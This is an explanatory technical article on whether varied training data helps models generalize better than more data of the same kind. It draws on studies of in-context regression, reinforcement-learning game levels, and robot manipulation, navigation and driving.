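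| Chance of success per answer | Groups of 8 with at least one success | Answers needed for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 29 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 29,956 |

When the chance of a correct answer is 1%, more than nine in ten groups are useless. But that chance may rise if learning from easier questions makes the model better at harder ones.

In October 2025, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, made the idea precise for best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and a checker picks the best. They compare the model with a reference source of good answers and define:

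Cov_N = the probability that an answer from the reference is at least N times as likely under the reference as under the model

The ratio in this definition, like the one in concentrability, divides how often good behaviour produces something by how often the existing source does. A single huge ratio makes C huge, whereas Cov_N measures how much of the good behaviour is out of reach with about N samples. Suppose 90% of the reference's answers are 10 times as likely under the reference as under the model, and the other 10% are 1,000 times as likely. Then Cov_100 is 10%. The model can match most of the reference's answers with around 100 samples, but it needs around 1,000 to match the rest.

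Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage in this sense is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed. For RL methods such as GRPO, they say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

Cross-entropy, the usual measure of pretraining, can mislead developers because a model that scores better on it may be a worse starting point for RL. It measures how well a model predicts text on average, while best-of-N depends on coverage, which is whether the model gives enough probability to good answers that it rarely produces. In an experiment on finding paths through graphs, an average closely related to cross-entropy kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse.

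The model's coverage comes initially from its training text. If that text contains hardly any good answers to a kind of question, Chen and colleagues think a model trained to predict the text is unlikely to give good answers either. Supervised fine-tuning can add coverage, for example with records of rare solution methods.

### Why coverage is not enough for transfer

Concentrability describes a single decision problem, in which the rules and the scoring stay the same between the records and the test. Transfer to another domain raises the further question of whether what was right in the old domain is still right in the new one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, give a bound that separates the two issues for a system that sorts cases into two classes:

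error in the new domain ≤ error in the training domain + ½d + λ

The first term is the system's error on fresh cases from the training domain. The term ½d measures how much the cases in the two domains differ, judged only by the rules the learner could have adopted. Two such rules may disagree more often in one domain than in the other, and ½d is the largest such difference over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors in the two domains that any single rule can achieve. If λ is large, no single rule works well in both.

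Suppose a software agent learns to accept or refuse returns at a shop with a 30-day limit, then moves to a shop with a 14-day limit. In both shops, 20% of requests concern purchases between 15 and 30 days old. If the agent sees only the age of the purchase, the requests look identical in the two shops, so the old records cover the new requests perfectly and ½d is zero. But any rule will get that 20% wrong in one shop or the other, so λ is 0.20. An agent that made no errors in the first shop will be wrong 20% of the time in the second, the most the bound allows.

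Suppose each request also states the shop's limit. A rule that compares the age with the stated limit is right in both shops, so λ falls to zero. However, the first shop's records fit two rules equally well, "accept up to 30 days" and "accept up to the stated limit", and the agent may have learned either. The two rules give the same answers in the first shop but different answers on 20% of requests in the second, so ½d is at least 0.20. Training on records from shops with several different limits would rule out the fixed 30-day rule, because it would make errors on those records. Breadth can help in this way only when the domains share a rule and the agent has the information to apply it.

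The bound is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting a score. Large neural networks can represent so many rules that some pair will usually disagree much more in one domain than in the other, so ½d can be close to its maximum of 1 even when transfer works well. Calculating λ requires correct answers from the new domain, which developers often lack. The bound also covers only single decisions, so it leaves out how errors compound when a wrong refusal changes what the customer does next. It does not show how many shops the agent must learn from before it adopts the general rule, which researchers have had to investigate by experiment.

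## How many different tasks turn memorising into a general method

Researchers have studied how much variety leads a model to learn a general rule, such as reading each shop's stated limit on returns. They used a problem simple enough that they could write down both the memorizing solution and the general one exactly.

### Regression inside a prompt

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. A prompt contains up to 16 examples of one task, and each example pairs eight input numbers, x, with a target, y. The target is the sum of each input multiplied by the matching number in w, plus a little random noise. The model predicts each target from the examples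 before it. Its weights do not change while it reads the prompt, so it must work out the task from the examples alone, which researchers call in-context learning.

The researchers drew a pool of M tasks from a bell curve centred on zero, and every training prompt used a task from this pool. Each prompt had new inputs and noise, so the model could memorise the tasks but not the prompts. They then tested it on freshly drawn tasks. In the main comparison, they varied M, the breadth of the training data, and kept its volume at 128 million prompts.

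The memorizing method stores all M tasks and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples in the prompt:

estimate of w = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the sum of task i's squared errors on the examples, σ² is the variance of the noise (0.25 in the main experiments), and the weights pᵢ add up to 1. No method does better than this one on tasks from the pool.

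Ridge regression stores no tasks:

estimate of w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Each row of X is one input from the prompt, y lists the targets, and I is the identity matrix. The formula finds the w that best fits the examples and pulls it slightly towards zero. No method does better when the task can be any draw from the bell curve.

Suppose w has only two numbers and the pool contains two tasks, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The model gets a prompt for a new task, (1, −1), in which the noise happens to be zero. The input (2, 0) has the target 2, and the input (0, 2) has the target −2. Task A predicts 2 and 0, for a total squared error of 4. Task B predicts 0 and 2, for a total of 20. The weights are proportional to e⁻⁸ and e⁻⁴⁰, so A gets practically all the weight and the memorising method estimates w as (1, 0). Ridge regression divides Xᵀy = (4, −4) by 4.25 and estimates w as about (0.94, −0.94). If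 the next input is (1, 3), the right answer is −2. The memorising method predicts 1 and ridge regression predicts −1.88.

If the hidden task had been A, the right answer would have been 1. The memorizing method would have given 1.00 and ridge regression 0.94. Every training prompt comes from a task in the pool, so training rewards memorizing. It is therefore surprising that a model trained this way would ever learn ridge regression.

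### Where the change happens

Models trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memorising method. They did almost as well as possible on the tasks they were trained on and badly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, the models moved away from memorising, and with enough tasks they matched ridge regression on new tasks.

The change was gradual at a fixed volume, so Raventós and colleagues located it by adding more prompts per task. Below a certain number of tasks, the extra prompts made the model's predictions more like those of the memorizing method. Above that number, they made them more like ridge regression. This threshold depended on the size of the model and the length of w:

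| Model | Numbers in w | Threshold number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 8 | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| 8 layers | 8 | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| 12 layers | 8 | about 16,384 |
| 12 layers | 16 | about 32,768 |
| 12 layers | 32 | about 65,536 |

Giving the 4-layer model eight times as many prompts per task did not change the number of tasks at which it switched from memorising to a general method. More data per task therefore improved performance on new tasks only when the pool of training tasks was already broad enough, and could worsen it when the pool was smaller.

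Adding layers or width to the small model raised its threshold, presumably because a larger network can memorise more tasks. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. To check whether a model with a large pool was memorising its tasks imprecisely, the researchers also tested a version of the memorising method that blurs each stored task. The transformer still did better on new tasks than this version with the best amount of blur.

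### Whether the general method lasts

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the change as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. The memorizing method makes smaller errors in training, but it is more complex because it has to store every task. They model the balance as:

log odds of memorizing = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorising method's training error is, ΔK is the penalty for its extra complexity, and α and γ are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. Early in training, N is small, so the model uses the simpler general method. As N grows, the first term can exceed the second, and a model that used to handle new tasks starts to memorise. A larger pool of training tasks raises ΔK and delays the switch.

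The two groups disagree about whether a large enough pool prevents memorizing altogether. Raventós and colleagues trained their small model for four times as long, and above the threshold it kept getting closer to ridge regression. With 256 or 512 tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues' models got closer to both ridge regression and the memorizing method, but they approached the memorizing method faster. Wurgaft and colleagues think all their models would probably memorize eventually, although it might take a very long time. But their pools were much smaller than the thresholds in the table, so the experiment does not settle what would happen to Raventós and colleagues' models.

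The number of tasks may matter less than which tasks are in the training pool. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that a model first learns simple statistics of its pool, such as the average task and how widely the tasks spread, and only later the details that distinguish one task from another. The general method needs only the simple statistics. A large random pool works well because it closely resembles a bell curve, which has no further details to learn, but a carefully chosen small pool can work too. In three dimensions, they trained a simple network with fixed internal features on just four tasks, spaced like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The network learned to solve new tasks almost perfectly and had not begun to memorize after a billion training examples.

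Turnbull and Simon also trained transformers on pools of 256 tasks that differed mainly in their kurtosis, a partial measure of how a pool departs from a bell curve. With an ordinary random pool, the model first generalized and then memorized. Reducing the kurtosis delayed memorizing, and when it was removed entirely, the model kept the general method throughout training. Every pool had the same number of tasks, so the difference came from which tasks it contained.

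### More tasks or more directions

A pool can also be very large and still leave out whole regions of possible tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) gave every w the same length, so tasks differ only in direction and each one is a point on a sphere. They trained transformers on tasks from a cap around one pole and tested them on the whole sphere. A cap's size is the angle from the pole to its edge, so a 90-degree cap covers half the sphere and a 180-degree cap covers all of it.

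With caps smaller than about 120 degrees, the models did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. With larger caps, they did almost equally well everywhere, even near the opposite pole, more than 50 degrees from any possible training task. This threshold was the same for transformers with 2, 3 and 10 layers. It rose to about 135 degrees when the researchers added noise to the targets.

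A 120-degree cap covers 75% of the sphere's surface in three dimensions and about 94% in ten, the number used in most of the experiments. The models therefore needed to train on much more than half of the possible tasks before they generalised to the rest, which in ten dimensions was only about 6%. But the transition stayed near 120 degrees when the number of dimensions changed, so it does not seem to depend on the share of tasks covered.

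Goddard and colleagues then varied the number of tasks from 4 to 2,048 along with the size of the cap. Models trained on too few tasks memorized them, while models trained on many tasks from a small cap learned a method that worked on new tasks only inside the cap. Models needed both many tasks and a large cap to handle the whole sphere. On tasks inside the cap, the specialized method beat ordinary least squares, a general method, when prompts had few examples, because it assumed that the task was near the pole.

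To see why directions matter, suppose w has three numbers and the third is zero in all of a million training tasks. A model can ignore the third input without making any errors in training. Adding a million more tasks of the same kind will not correct this, but using a much smaller pool in which the third number varies would.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for a simplified transformer and very long prompts in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*. If some training tasks use only the first number and others only the second, the model can solve tasks that combine the two, which it never saw in training. When new tasks lie at an angle θ to all the directions in training, the model's expected squared error is q sin²θ + σ², where q is the number of dimensions that the training tasks cover. The avoidable part of this error, q sin²θ, is a quarter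 of its maximum at 30 degrees.

This does not fully explain the 120-degree result, because even a 15-degree cap contains some variation in every direction. The amount of variation probably matters too. Tasks in a small cap are nearly identical, so treating every task as if it pointed roughly towards the pole adds little to a model's training error.

### Levels of a video game

Earlier experiments used video games to study the same question in systems that act. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) built CoinRun, a game that can generate an almost unlimited number of levels. The player dodges obstacles to reach a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the level. This fixed position caused problems in later research. The researchers used RL to train agents on different numbers of levels of CoinRun and of a maze game, then tested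 them on new levels of the same game. Within each game, every agent trained for the same number of steps, so the agents differed in the breadth of their experience but not the amount.

| Training levels | CoinRun: training levels solved | CoinRun: new levels solved | Mazes: training levels solved | Mazes: new levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 92.1% | 68.1% |
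| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 87.5% |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6% | 97.7% |

The agents improved steadily on new levels as the number of training levels grew, with no sudden change. The gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones almost closed at about 4,000 training levels in CoinRun, but at around 64,000 in the mazes. A smaller network trained on 16,000 CoinRun levels solved only 87.6% of new ones.

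The number of levels needed also depended on the training method. With 500 CoinRun levels, the researchers narrowed the gap between performance on training levels and new ones by covering random parts of the image, penalizing large weights or making the agent sometimes act at random. Random actions helped most.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to 16 games, together called Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their scores on those levels and on new ones. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised scores on the training levels. The researchers suggest that easier levels taught skills that helped with harder ones. They also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, as in many commercial games. These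 agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

Larger networks did better on new Procgen levels, but larger transformers needed more regression tasks before they stopped memorising. This may be because a network that plays games must also learn to recognise objects in images. The smallest network in the Procgen study could barely learn the games.

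Later work confirmed that the number of levels needed varies with the game. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that 1,000 levels were enough in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, but Procgen games took more than 10,000. Most researchers still keep the number of levels low and look for methods that learn more from them. The standard Procgen test allows 200 easy levels or 500 hard ones, and *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) notes that leading RL methods still left large gaps in all 16 games. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses the same 200 easy levels.

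### What theorists mean by diverse tasks

Theorists have a definition of task diversity that does not depend on the number of tasks. They assume all the tasks share a representation, h, which turns raw input into a few useful features, and that each task applies its own simple rule, f, to those features. For example, a robot might estimate the width and weight of any object it handles, then use these estimates differently for stacking and for lifting.

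According to *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (2020), the data needed to learn the representation from t diverse tasks scales with C(H) + tC(F), where C(H) and C(F) measure the complexity of the possible representations and rules. A new task then needs data in proportion to C(F) alone. If C(H) is 10,000 and C(F) is 10, then 100 tasks together need about 11,000 units of data. One more task needs about 10, compared with 10,010 if learned from scratch.

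The saving depends on the tasks being diverse in a particular sense. *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions* (2021) gives a condition that must hold for every representation the learner might choose:

error on the new task ≤ ν × error on the training tasks + μ

Each error is the lowest that any permitted rule can achieve with that representation, and transfer is better when ν and μ are small. Suppose all the training tasks depend only on width. A representation that leaves out weight has no error on them but a large error on lifting, so no value of ν helps, and μ has to be as large as the lifting error. Adding more tasks that depend only on width would not change this. The training tasks are diverse if any flaw in the representation that would cause errors on later tasks also causes errors during training.

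This theory assumes that the learner has some data from the new task, which it can use to fit a new rule. The examples in a regression prompt serve a similar purpose, but the game agents had no practice on their test levels.

### From small experiments to large models

The thresholds themselves are a poor guide to large language models. Doubling the number of layers from 4 to 8, along with the width, raised the regression threshold about eightfold. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), which studies a simplified model on tasks with ten numbers, error on new tasks rose during training on 10 tasks but fell steadily during training on 100. A developer therefore cannot conclude that 16,384 kinds of office work would be enough for an agent. It is also unclear how to count them. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide a large collection of text into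 tasks. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), which compares specialized models with general ones, also cautions that this evidence comes from narrower settings than in-context learning as a whole.

One short formula solves all the regression tasks, which may not be true of tasks in real domains. Goddard and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers mostly failed when the relationship between inputs and targets changed between training and testing, even after training on diverse tasks. Mathematics and law may share some methods of reasoning, but no known formula covers both. A software agent also affects what it sees next, unlike a model that predicts numbers, so experiments with agents are needed to find how many environments such an agent needs.

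The qualitative findings are more likely to carry over because they appeared in different kinds of systems. Both the transformers and the game players could do very well on their training tasks but fail on new ones, and more varied training reduced these failures without any increase in the amount of data. For a developer whose model does well only on familiar tasks, these experiments suggest that adding tasks that require something new would help more than collecting more examples of the old ones.

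## Robots and vehicles in places they were not trained in

A robot that learned to pour water in some kitchens may have to pour it in a kitchen that is not in its training data. The place and the objects are new, but the task and the robot's body are the same. The breadth of the data is relatively easy to separate from its volume here, because a team can count the places and choose how many recordings to make in each.

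### Thirty-two places

Later work followed the pattern of the 2024 study *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. People recorded demonstrations with a hand-held gripper that had a camera, so they could work in ordinary rooms without a robot. The two main tasks were pouring from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. For each task, the researchers collected about 110 usable demonstrations in each of 32 places, with different objects in every place.

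They then trained 21 policies per task on different parts of this collection, using between 1 and 32 places and various fractions of the demonstrations. They tested each policy on a robot arm in eight new places with new objects, five times per place. Testers gave each step of the task up to 3 points, and the researchers scaled the total so that a perfect policy scores 1. The policies ran in shuffled order from the same starting positions, which made it harder for testers to favour one.

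Some of these policies had trained on roughly the same number of demonstrations, about 900, from different numbers of places:

| Places, each with its own objects | Demonstrations per place | Score for pouring | Score for placing the mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 112 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 16 | about 56 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 32 | about 28 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Recording more demonstrations in the same places helped much less. A pouring policy trained on data from eight places scored 0.69 with about 230 demonstrations and 0.63 with about 900. In another experiment, with 16 places and 64 sets of objects, the pouring score was 0.78 with 800 demonstrations and 0.73 with 6,400.

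New places were harder for the robots than new objects. Policies trained on eight objects in one room scored about 0.8 on new objects in that room. Policies trained on one object in eight rooms scored 0.69 on the pouring task and 0.60 on the mouse task in new rooms. Using several objects per room helped when there were few rooms, but made little difference with 16 rooms. The researchers therefore recommend visiting as many places as possible and recording about 50 demonstrations in each with one set of objects.

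They tested this advice on two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data in one afternoon, from 32 places per task. In new places with new objects, the robot folded the towel in 87.5% of attempts and unplugged the charger in 90%, similar to its success rates of 85% for pouring and 92.5% for the mouse task. Results still varied by place. The pouring policy succeeded every time in four of the eight test places, but in only two of five attempts in another. The tasks were also fairly simple. For example, the bottle stayed capped and the towel needed only one more fold.

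Thirty-two places were enough only because the policy's vision network, DINOv2, had already learned from a large collection of images, much broader than the demonstrations. Replacing it with a network of the same size trained from scratch lowered the pouring score from 0.90 to 0.03.

### A prediction from the power law

The researchers found that the gap between a policy's score and a perfect score shrinks approximately as a power law, which means that each doubling of the number of places cuts the gap by the same proportion. For the mouse task, their scores fit this formula, where N is the number of places, each with its own objects:

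1 − score ≈ 1.263 × N^(−0.683)

Doubling N multiplies the gap by 2^(−0.683), or about 0.62, so it removes 38% of the remaining gap. To reach a score of 0.99, the gap must fall to 0.01:

N ≈ (1.263 / 0.01)^(1/0.683) ≈ 1,190

The researchers' own figure is 1,191 places, which would take about 60,000 demonstrations at 50 per place. They left the prediction for others to test.

The estimate is only a rough guide, because the formula behind it rests on six measurements and does not fit them closely. For a single place, the formula gives a gap of 1.26, although the gap can't be more than 1. For 32 places it gives 0.12, while the measured gap was 0.08. If we start from that measured gap and keep the same rate of improvement, the robot would need only about 660 places. The formula also assumes that enough places would remove every error, but more places won't help if the gripper can't hold a certain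 shape of mouse.

### Sidewalks in four countries

Errors have more time to compound when a robot travels than when it picks up a small object. In *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026) trained navigation policies on recordings from small sidewalk robots that the public steers over the internet as a game. After cleaning, the recordings totaled 4,565 hours from 161 locations in 35 countries. The policies had no map and computed a speed and direction from a camera image and the estimated distance and direction to the goal.

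The researchers trained 21 policies, varying the number of locations and the hours of data from each. They tested the policies in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana, and removed all training data recorded within 95 kilometres of the test sites. Each policy made three attempts at each of 30 stretches of sidewalk, which were 30 to 90 metres long. Across all experiments, the robots drove 125 kilometres.

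With the total held at 128 hours, the failure rate fell in proportion to N^(−0.229), where N is the number of locations. Doubling the number of locations therefore cut failures by about 15%, so a policy that failed on 40% of stretches would be expected to fail on 34%. With only 90 attempts per policy, chance could produce a difference of that size between two policies, so the evidence comes from the trend across many policies, which showed no sign of levelling off at 64 locations.

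Adding hours from the same locations had almost no effect, and two hours per location already seemed to be enough. This may be partly because each robot in the game stays near its home base, so the recordings from one location mostly repeat the same route with different players at different times. Like the extra laps of the racing game in Ross and colleagues' experiment, these extra hours add few new situations. Extra hours on unfamiliar streets nearby might have helped more.

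Progress was much slower than in the manipulation study. At these rates, halving the failures on sidewalks takes about 21 times as many locations, compared with just under three times as many to halve the gap on the mouse task. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different things, but a developer can't assume that 32 places will be enough for every task.

The choice of locations also matters. Policies trained on one set of eight locations got stuck spinning in circles at the Kenyan site and did worse than expected from the trend. The problem disappeared when the researchers added more locations. Each larger set contained the smaller ones, so they tested only one order of adding locations, and another order might have given a somewhat different curve.

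Suomela and colleagues also found that broad data was more useful than a small amount of local data, but that combining the two worked best. A policy trained on 3,600 hours from 153 other locations needed 0.86 human interventions per 100 metres of progress. Policies trained only on 25 hours from the test location needed 1.86, and they tended to repeat the recorded route regardless of the goal. One of them drove only straight ahead, for reasons the researchers could not determine, which makes the local policies' average look worse. A policy trained on both broad and local data needed 0.67 interventions and travelled 123 metres on average before its first failure, compared with 64 metres for the policy without local data.

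### Roads in other cities and other weather

*Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, 2026) reports a similar advantage for driving, but its experiment is harder to interpret. Jaiswal trained world models, which predict how a scene will develop but do not choose actions. Each model received the positions and movements of up to 21 road users and predicted an internal summary of what they would do next. He measured the models' prediction error on nearly 25,000 scenes from Miami and Austin that he had left out of training.

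Models trained on 63,000 scenes from the nuPlan dataset, which covers other cities, had an average error of 0.273. Models trained on the same number of scenes from a mix of nuPlan and a second dataset, Argoverse 2, had an error of 0.228, 16.5% lower. Jaiswal trained three models of each kind, and the difference between the two kinds was larger than the variation within each kind.

However, the test scenes also come from Argoverse 2, whose training scenes are from the same cities, Miami and Austin. Jaiswal drew the mixture at random from 63,000 nuPlan scenes and about 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenes, so roughly three quarters of it came from the test cities. The mixed models may have done better because they were trained on scenes from those cities, not because their data were more varied. NuPlan also covers several cities in two countries, although Jaiswal counts it as one geography.

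A model trained only on all 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenes had an error of 0.264, which is some evidence that variety helps. But Jaiswal trained it only once, the training became unstable, and he warns against relying on the result. The error also depends on internal summaries that each model learned for itself, so a model can get a lower error if its summaries are easier to predict. To show that breadth helps in new cities, an experiment would need to leave the test cities out of every training set and check how well a car drives.

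*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) tested policies by having them drive in a simulator built from real recordings. Training in several kinds of conditions instead of one raised success in unfamiliar urban settings from 60.6% to 70.1%, but slightly lowered it in familiar conditions. That trade-off is reasonable for a car that must go anywhere, but perhaps not for a shuttle that always drives the same route.

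Going from 5 recorded drives to 14 also raised success in unfamiliar conditions, by 11.8 percentage points. Part of this gain may come from variety as well as volume, because each new drive may show new bends and new traffic, unlike another hour on the same sidewalk. Mallak and Maalouf found that choosing difficult conditions for the training drives could make up for having fewer drives.

As in the manipulation study, earlier training on images made a large difference. A policy trained only on 14 drives in rural summer daylight succeeded in 57.2% of unfamiliar conditions on average. Policies trained on the same drives, but using image features from networks trained on large general collections, reached 84% to 88.5%. The best of these took more than two seconds per decision, far too slow for a moving car, but the others were much faster. Some of the breadth a driving policy needs can therefore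 come from ordinary pictures, which cost much less than recorded drives.

### New people and new scenes

A team that records demonstrations in more homes usually records more people too. *EgoVerse* separates the effects of place and person with a controlled set of recordings in which 16 people perform tasks such as folding clothes in up to 16 scenes. The researchers trained models to predict a person's hand movements, then tested them on people or scenes left out of the training data.

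With the total held at two hours of data from one scene, training on more people helped the models predict a new person's movements. The same was true with eight hours spread over eight scenes. For new scenes, the number of training scenes mattered most. Beyond a moderate amount of data, more recordings in the same scenes added little, while more scenes continued to help. When the researchers varied the numbers of people and scenes together within a total of four hours, extra people made less difference as the number of scenes increased. The most useful kind of variety therefore depends on what will be new when the system is in use.

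These comparisons used no robots, and the researchers acknowledge that they still need robot trials. Prediction error can mislead because it measures how closely a model matches a person's recorded movements, not whether its own movements would complete the task. In *Data Scaling Laws*, the error sometimes tracked real performance very closely. But when the number of training objects for pouring rose to 16, the error went up while the robot's performance improved. In another case, a training method that needs fewer resources had a lower error than the standard one (0.0049 compared with 0.006) but also a lower score on the robot (0.72 compared with 0.90).

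*EgoVerse* did use robot trials to test a related question, whether varied recordings of people help a robot. Eight hours of such recordings helped little on their own, but they did help when the training also included a couple of hours of people doing the task in the robot's own setting. This suggests that varied data may need to be combined with some closely matching data, at least when a robot learns from human demonstrations.

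### From 3,000 hours to 100,000

Several companies have reported that robots keep improving as the hours of training data increase, which may seem to contradict the studies above. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, trained a model called LingBot-VLA on 3,000 to 20,000 hours of recordings from nine types of robot. Its success rate on 25 tasks rose as the hours increased, with no sign of levelling off.

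Before testing, the team trained each model further on 130 demonstrations of each task. They then tested it on the same robots that had recorded those demonstrations, in matching conditions, so the experiment did not test how the models perform in new places. The tasks were hard, and the final model succeeded in only about 17% of attempts across the full set of 100 tasks. The experiment shows that training on a larger collection of data helps a robot when it is then trained on a specific task.

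*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) does provide evidence about new places. Xiaomi collected over 100,000 hours of recordings, mostly of people using hand-held grippers like those in the 2024 study. By its count, the recordings cover more than 1,700 scenarios, from homes to factories and outdoor spaces. To limit computation, the researchers measured the effect of data volume using only about 20,000 of these hours, training models on 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of that amount. With the two smallest sets, the error on new recordings fell at first and then rose as the models memorized their training data, which is known as overfitting. With the two larger sets, the error kept falling.

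The researchers then trained the models on robot data and tested them on household jobs, such as tidying a sofa, in places that were not in the training data. According to The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models*, the success rate rose from about 25% to 75% as the amount of earlier training data increased. These success rates are stronger evidence than prediction error alone.

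Neither team held variety fixed while adding hours, so we can't tell from their results which of the two helped. Variety and volume also grew together in LingBot-VLA 2.0, described in *From Foundation to Application* (2026). Its training data grew to about 60,000 hours, the number of robot configurations rose from 9 to 20, and the developers added 10,000 hours of first-person video.

Even a count of places would not fully settle the matter. If a researcher picked one eighth of Xiaomi's clips at random, nearly all of the places would probably still appear, so an improvement from using the rest could not come mainly from new places. It could come from new activities, because Xiaomi's collection averages almost 60 hours per scenario and covers more than 260 tasks. Another hour in the same kitchen may therefore show a different activity, whereas in the 2024 study it showed the same bottle and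 mug. This difference could explain why extra hours stopped helping on a single task but continued to help models that learn many tasks at once.

A direct test of whether the number of places matters would be to train one model on 10,000 hours of data from 200 places and another on 10,000 hours from 1,600 places, with the same mix of tasks, then repeat both at 20,000 hours. Each model would need trials on real robots in new places. This would be expensive, but Xiaomi's collection appears large enough to supply the data.

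### What counts as one more place

Researchers have no common unit of diversity, so their results are hard to combine. The manipulation study counts rooms, each with its own objects. Suomela and colleagues join recordings less than 100 metres apart into one location, so a location can be a short street or a whole neighbourhood. Jaiswal counts datasets. The studies therefore measure how fast errors fall as rooms, locations or datasets are added, and a developer can't use the rate from one study to plan another kind of data collection.

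Two places can also differ a lot or very little. Mallak and Maalouf changed one condition at a time and found that moving from country roads to city streets, or from day to night, reduced success by about 31%. Different road users, such as animals instead of cars, reduced it by about 10%, and moderate rain by about 7%. Some combinations of changes were particularly harmful, especially a new season with a new time of day. A team that has recorded only country roads in daylight would therefore probably gain more from a few drives at night or in a city than from many more daytime drives through similar villages, even though the villages would add more places to its dataset.

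## Robots given new tasks and new bodies

A robot that pours water in an unfamiliar kitchen is still doing a task it was trained for, but a new task, or the same task with different arms, may require movements absent from its training data. The most detailed evidence on such changes comes from π0.7, the Physical Intelligence model. Ai and colleagues announced it in April 2026 and reported "first signs of compositional generalization", meaning that the model combined skills from different tasks to do something new.

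### What π0.7 takes in

π0.7 has five billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), most of them in a model already trained on pictures and text. A smaller network turns that model's output into movements. Besides the current camera images and joint positions, π0.7 receives up to six earlier frames from each camera, a written task ("clean up the kitchen"), a written next step ("open the fridge door"), and labels for speed and quality. It can also receive subgoal images, which show what the camera views should look like a few seconds later. A separate image generator produces these at least every four seconds. π0.7 plans the robot's next 50 movements, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before π0.7 plans again.

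Its training data include demonstrations on many kinds of robot, attempts by earlier models, first-person video of people, and pictures and text from the web.

### Removing the most varied fifth

To test how much task variety matters, Ai and colleagues trained two versions of π0.7, each on 80% of the full model's data. One version lacked the 20% with the most varied tasks, and the other lacked a random 20%. The team compared both with the full model on short jobs for which it had collected no data, from a set that included pressing down the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping a pair of headphones. On every job tested, the version without the most varied data did much worse than the other two models.

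The amount of data can't explain that result. It may have occurred because the most varied fifth probably contained many of the movements closest to the test jobs. If that fifth included someone wiping a pair of glasses, removing it took away a near match for wiping headphones, whereas a random cut would probably have left other near matches in place. The researchers caution that very large datasets are hard to divide cleanly by diversity. Whether variety itself or the near matches made the difference, a team deciding what to record next has reason to favor variety, since a varied collection is more likely to contain a near match.

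### More tasks or more demonstrations

Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa365*, studied the same question in simulated kitchens, where they could count the tasks. They trained a model on human demonstrations of either 50 or 300 tasks, with 100 demonstrations of each. They then gave it 50 demonstrations of each test task and measured its success on those that combine several skills. Only some of these had appeared in the earlier training.

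| Earlier training | Success on jobs in the earlier training | Success on other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 11.2% |
| 50 tasks | 26.2% | 23.8% |
| 300 tasks | 28.7% | 32.3% |
| 300 tasks and 1,615 hours of generated demonstrations | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Increasing the number of training tasks from 50 to 300 raised scores by 8.5 points on tasks new to the model and by 2.5 points on familiar ones. The 50-task set already contained the familiar tasks, which may be why the extra ones helped less there. The larger set also had six times as many demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of volume. Comparing 100 demonstrations of each of 50 tasks with about 17 of each of 300 would separate them by keeping the total number of demonstrations roughly equal.

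The last row partly tests whether more data helps when the number of tasks stays the same. A program generated the extra demonstrations by adapting human ones. They increased the total hours about fivefold, but success on new jobs fell by almost ten points. The fall was only about two points with 500 demonstrations of each test task instead of 50. The generated demonstrations varied in quality and covered only single skills, and either could explain the fall.

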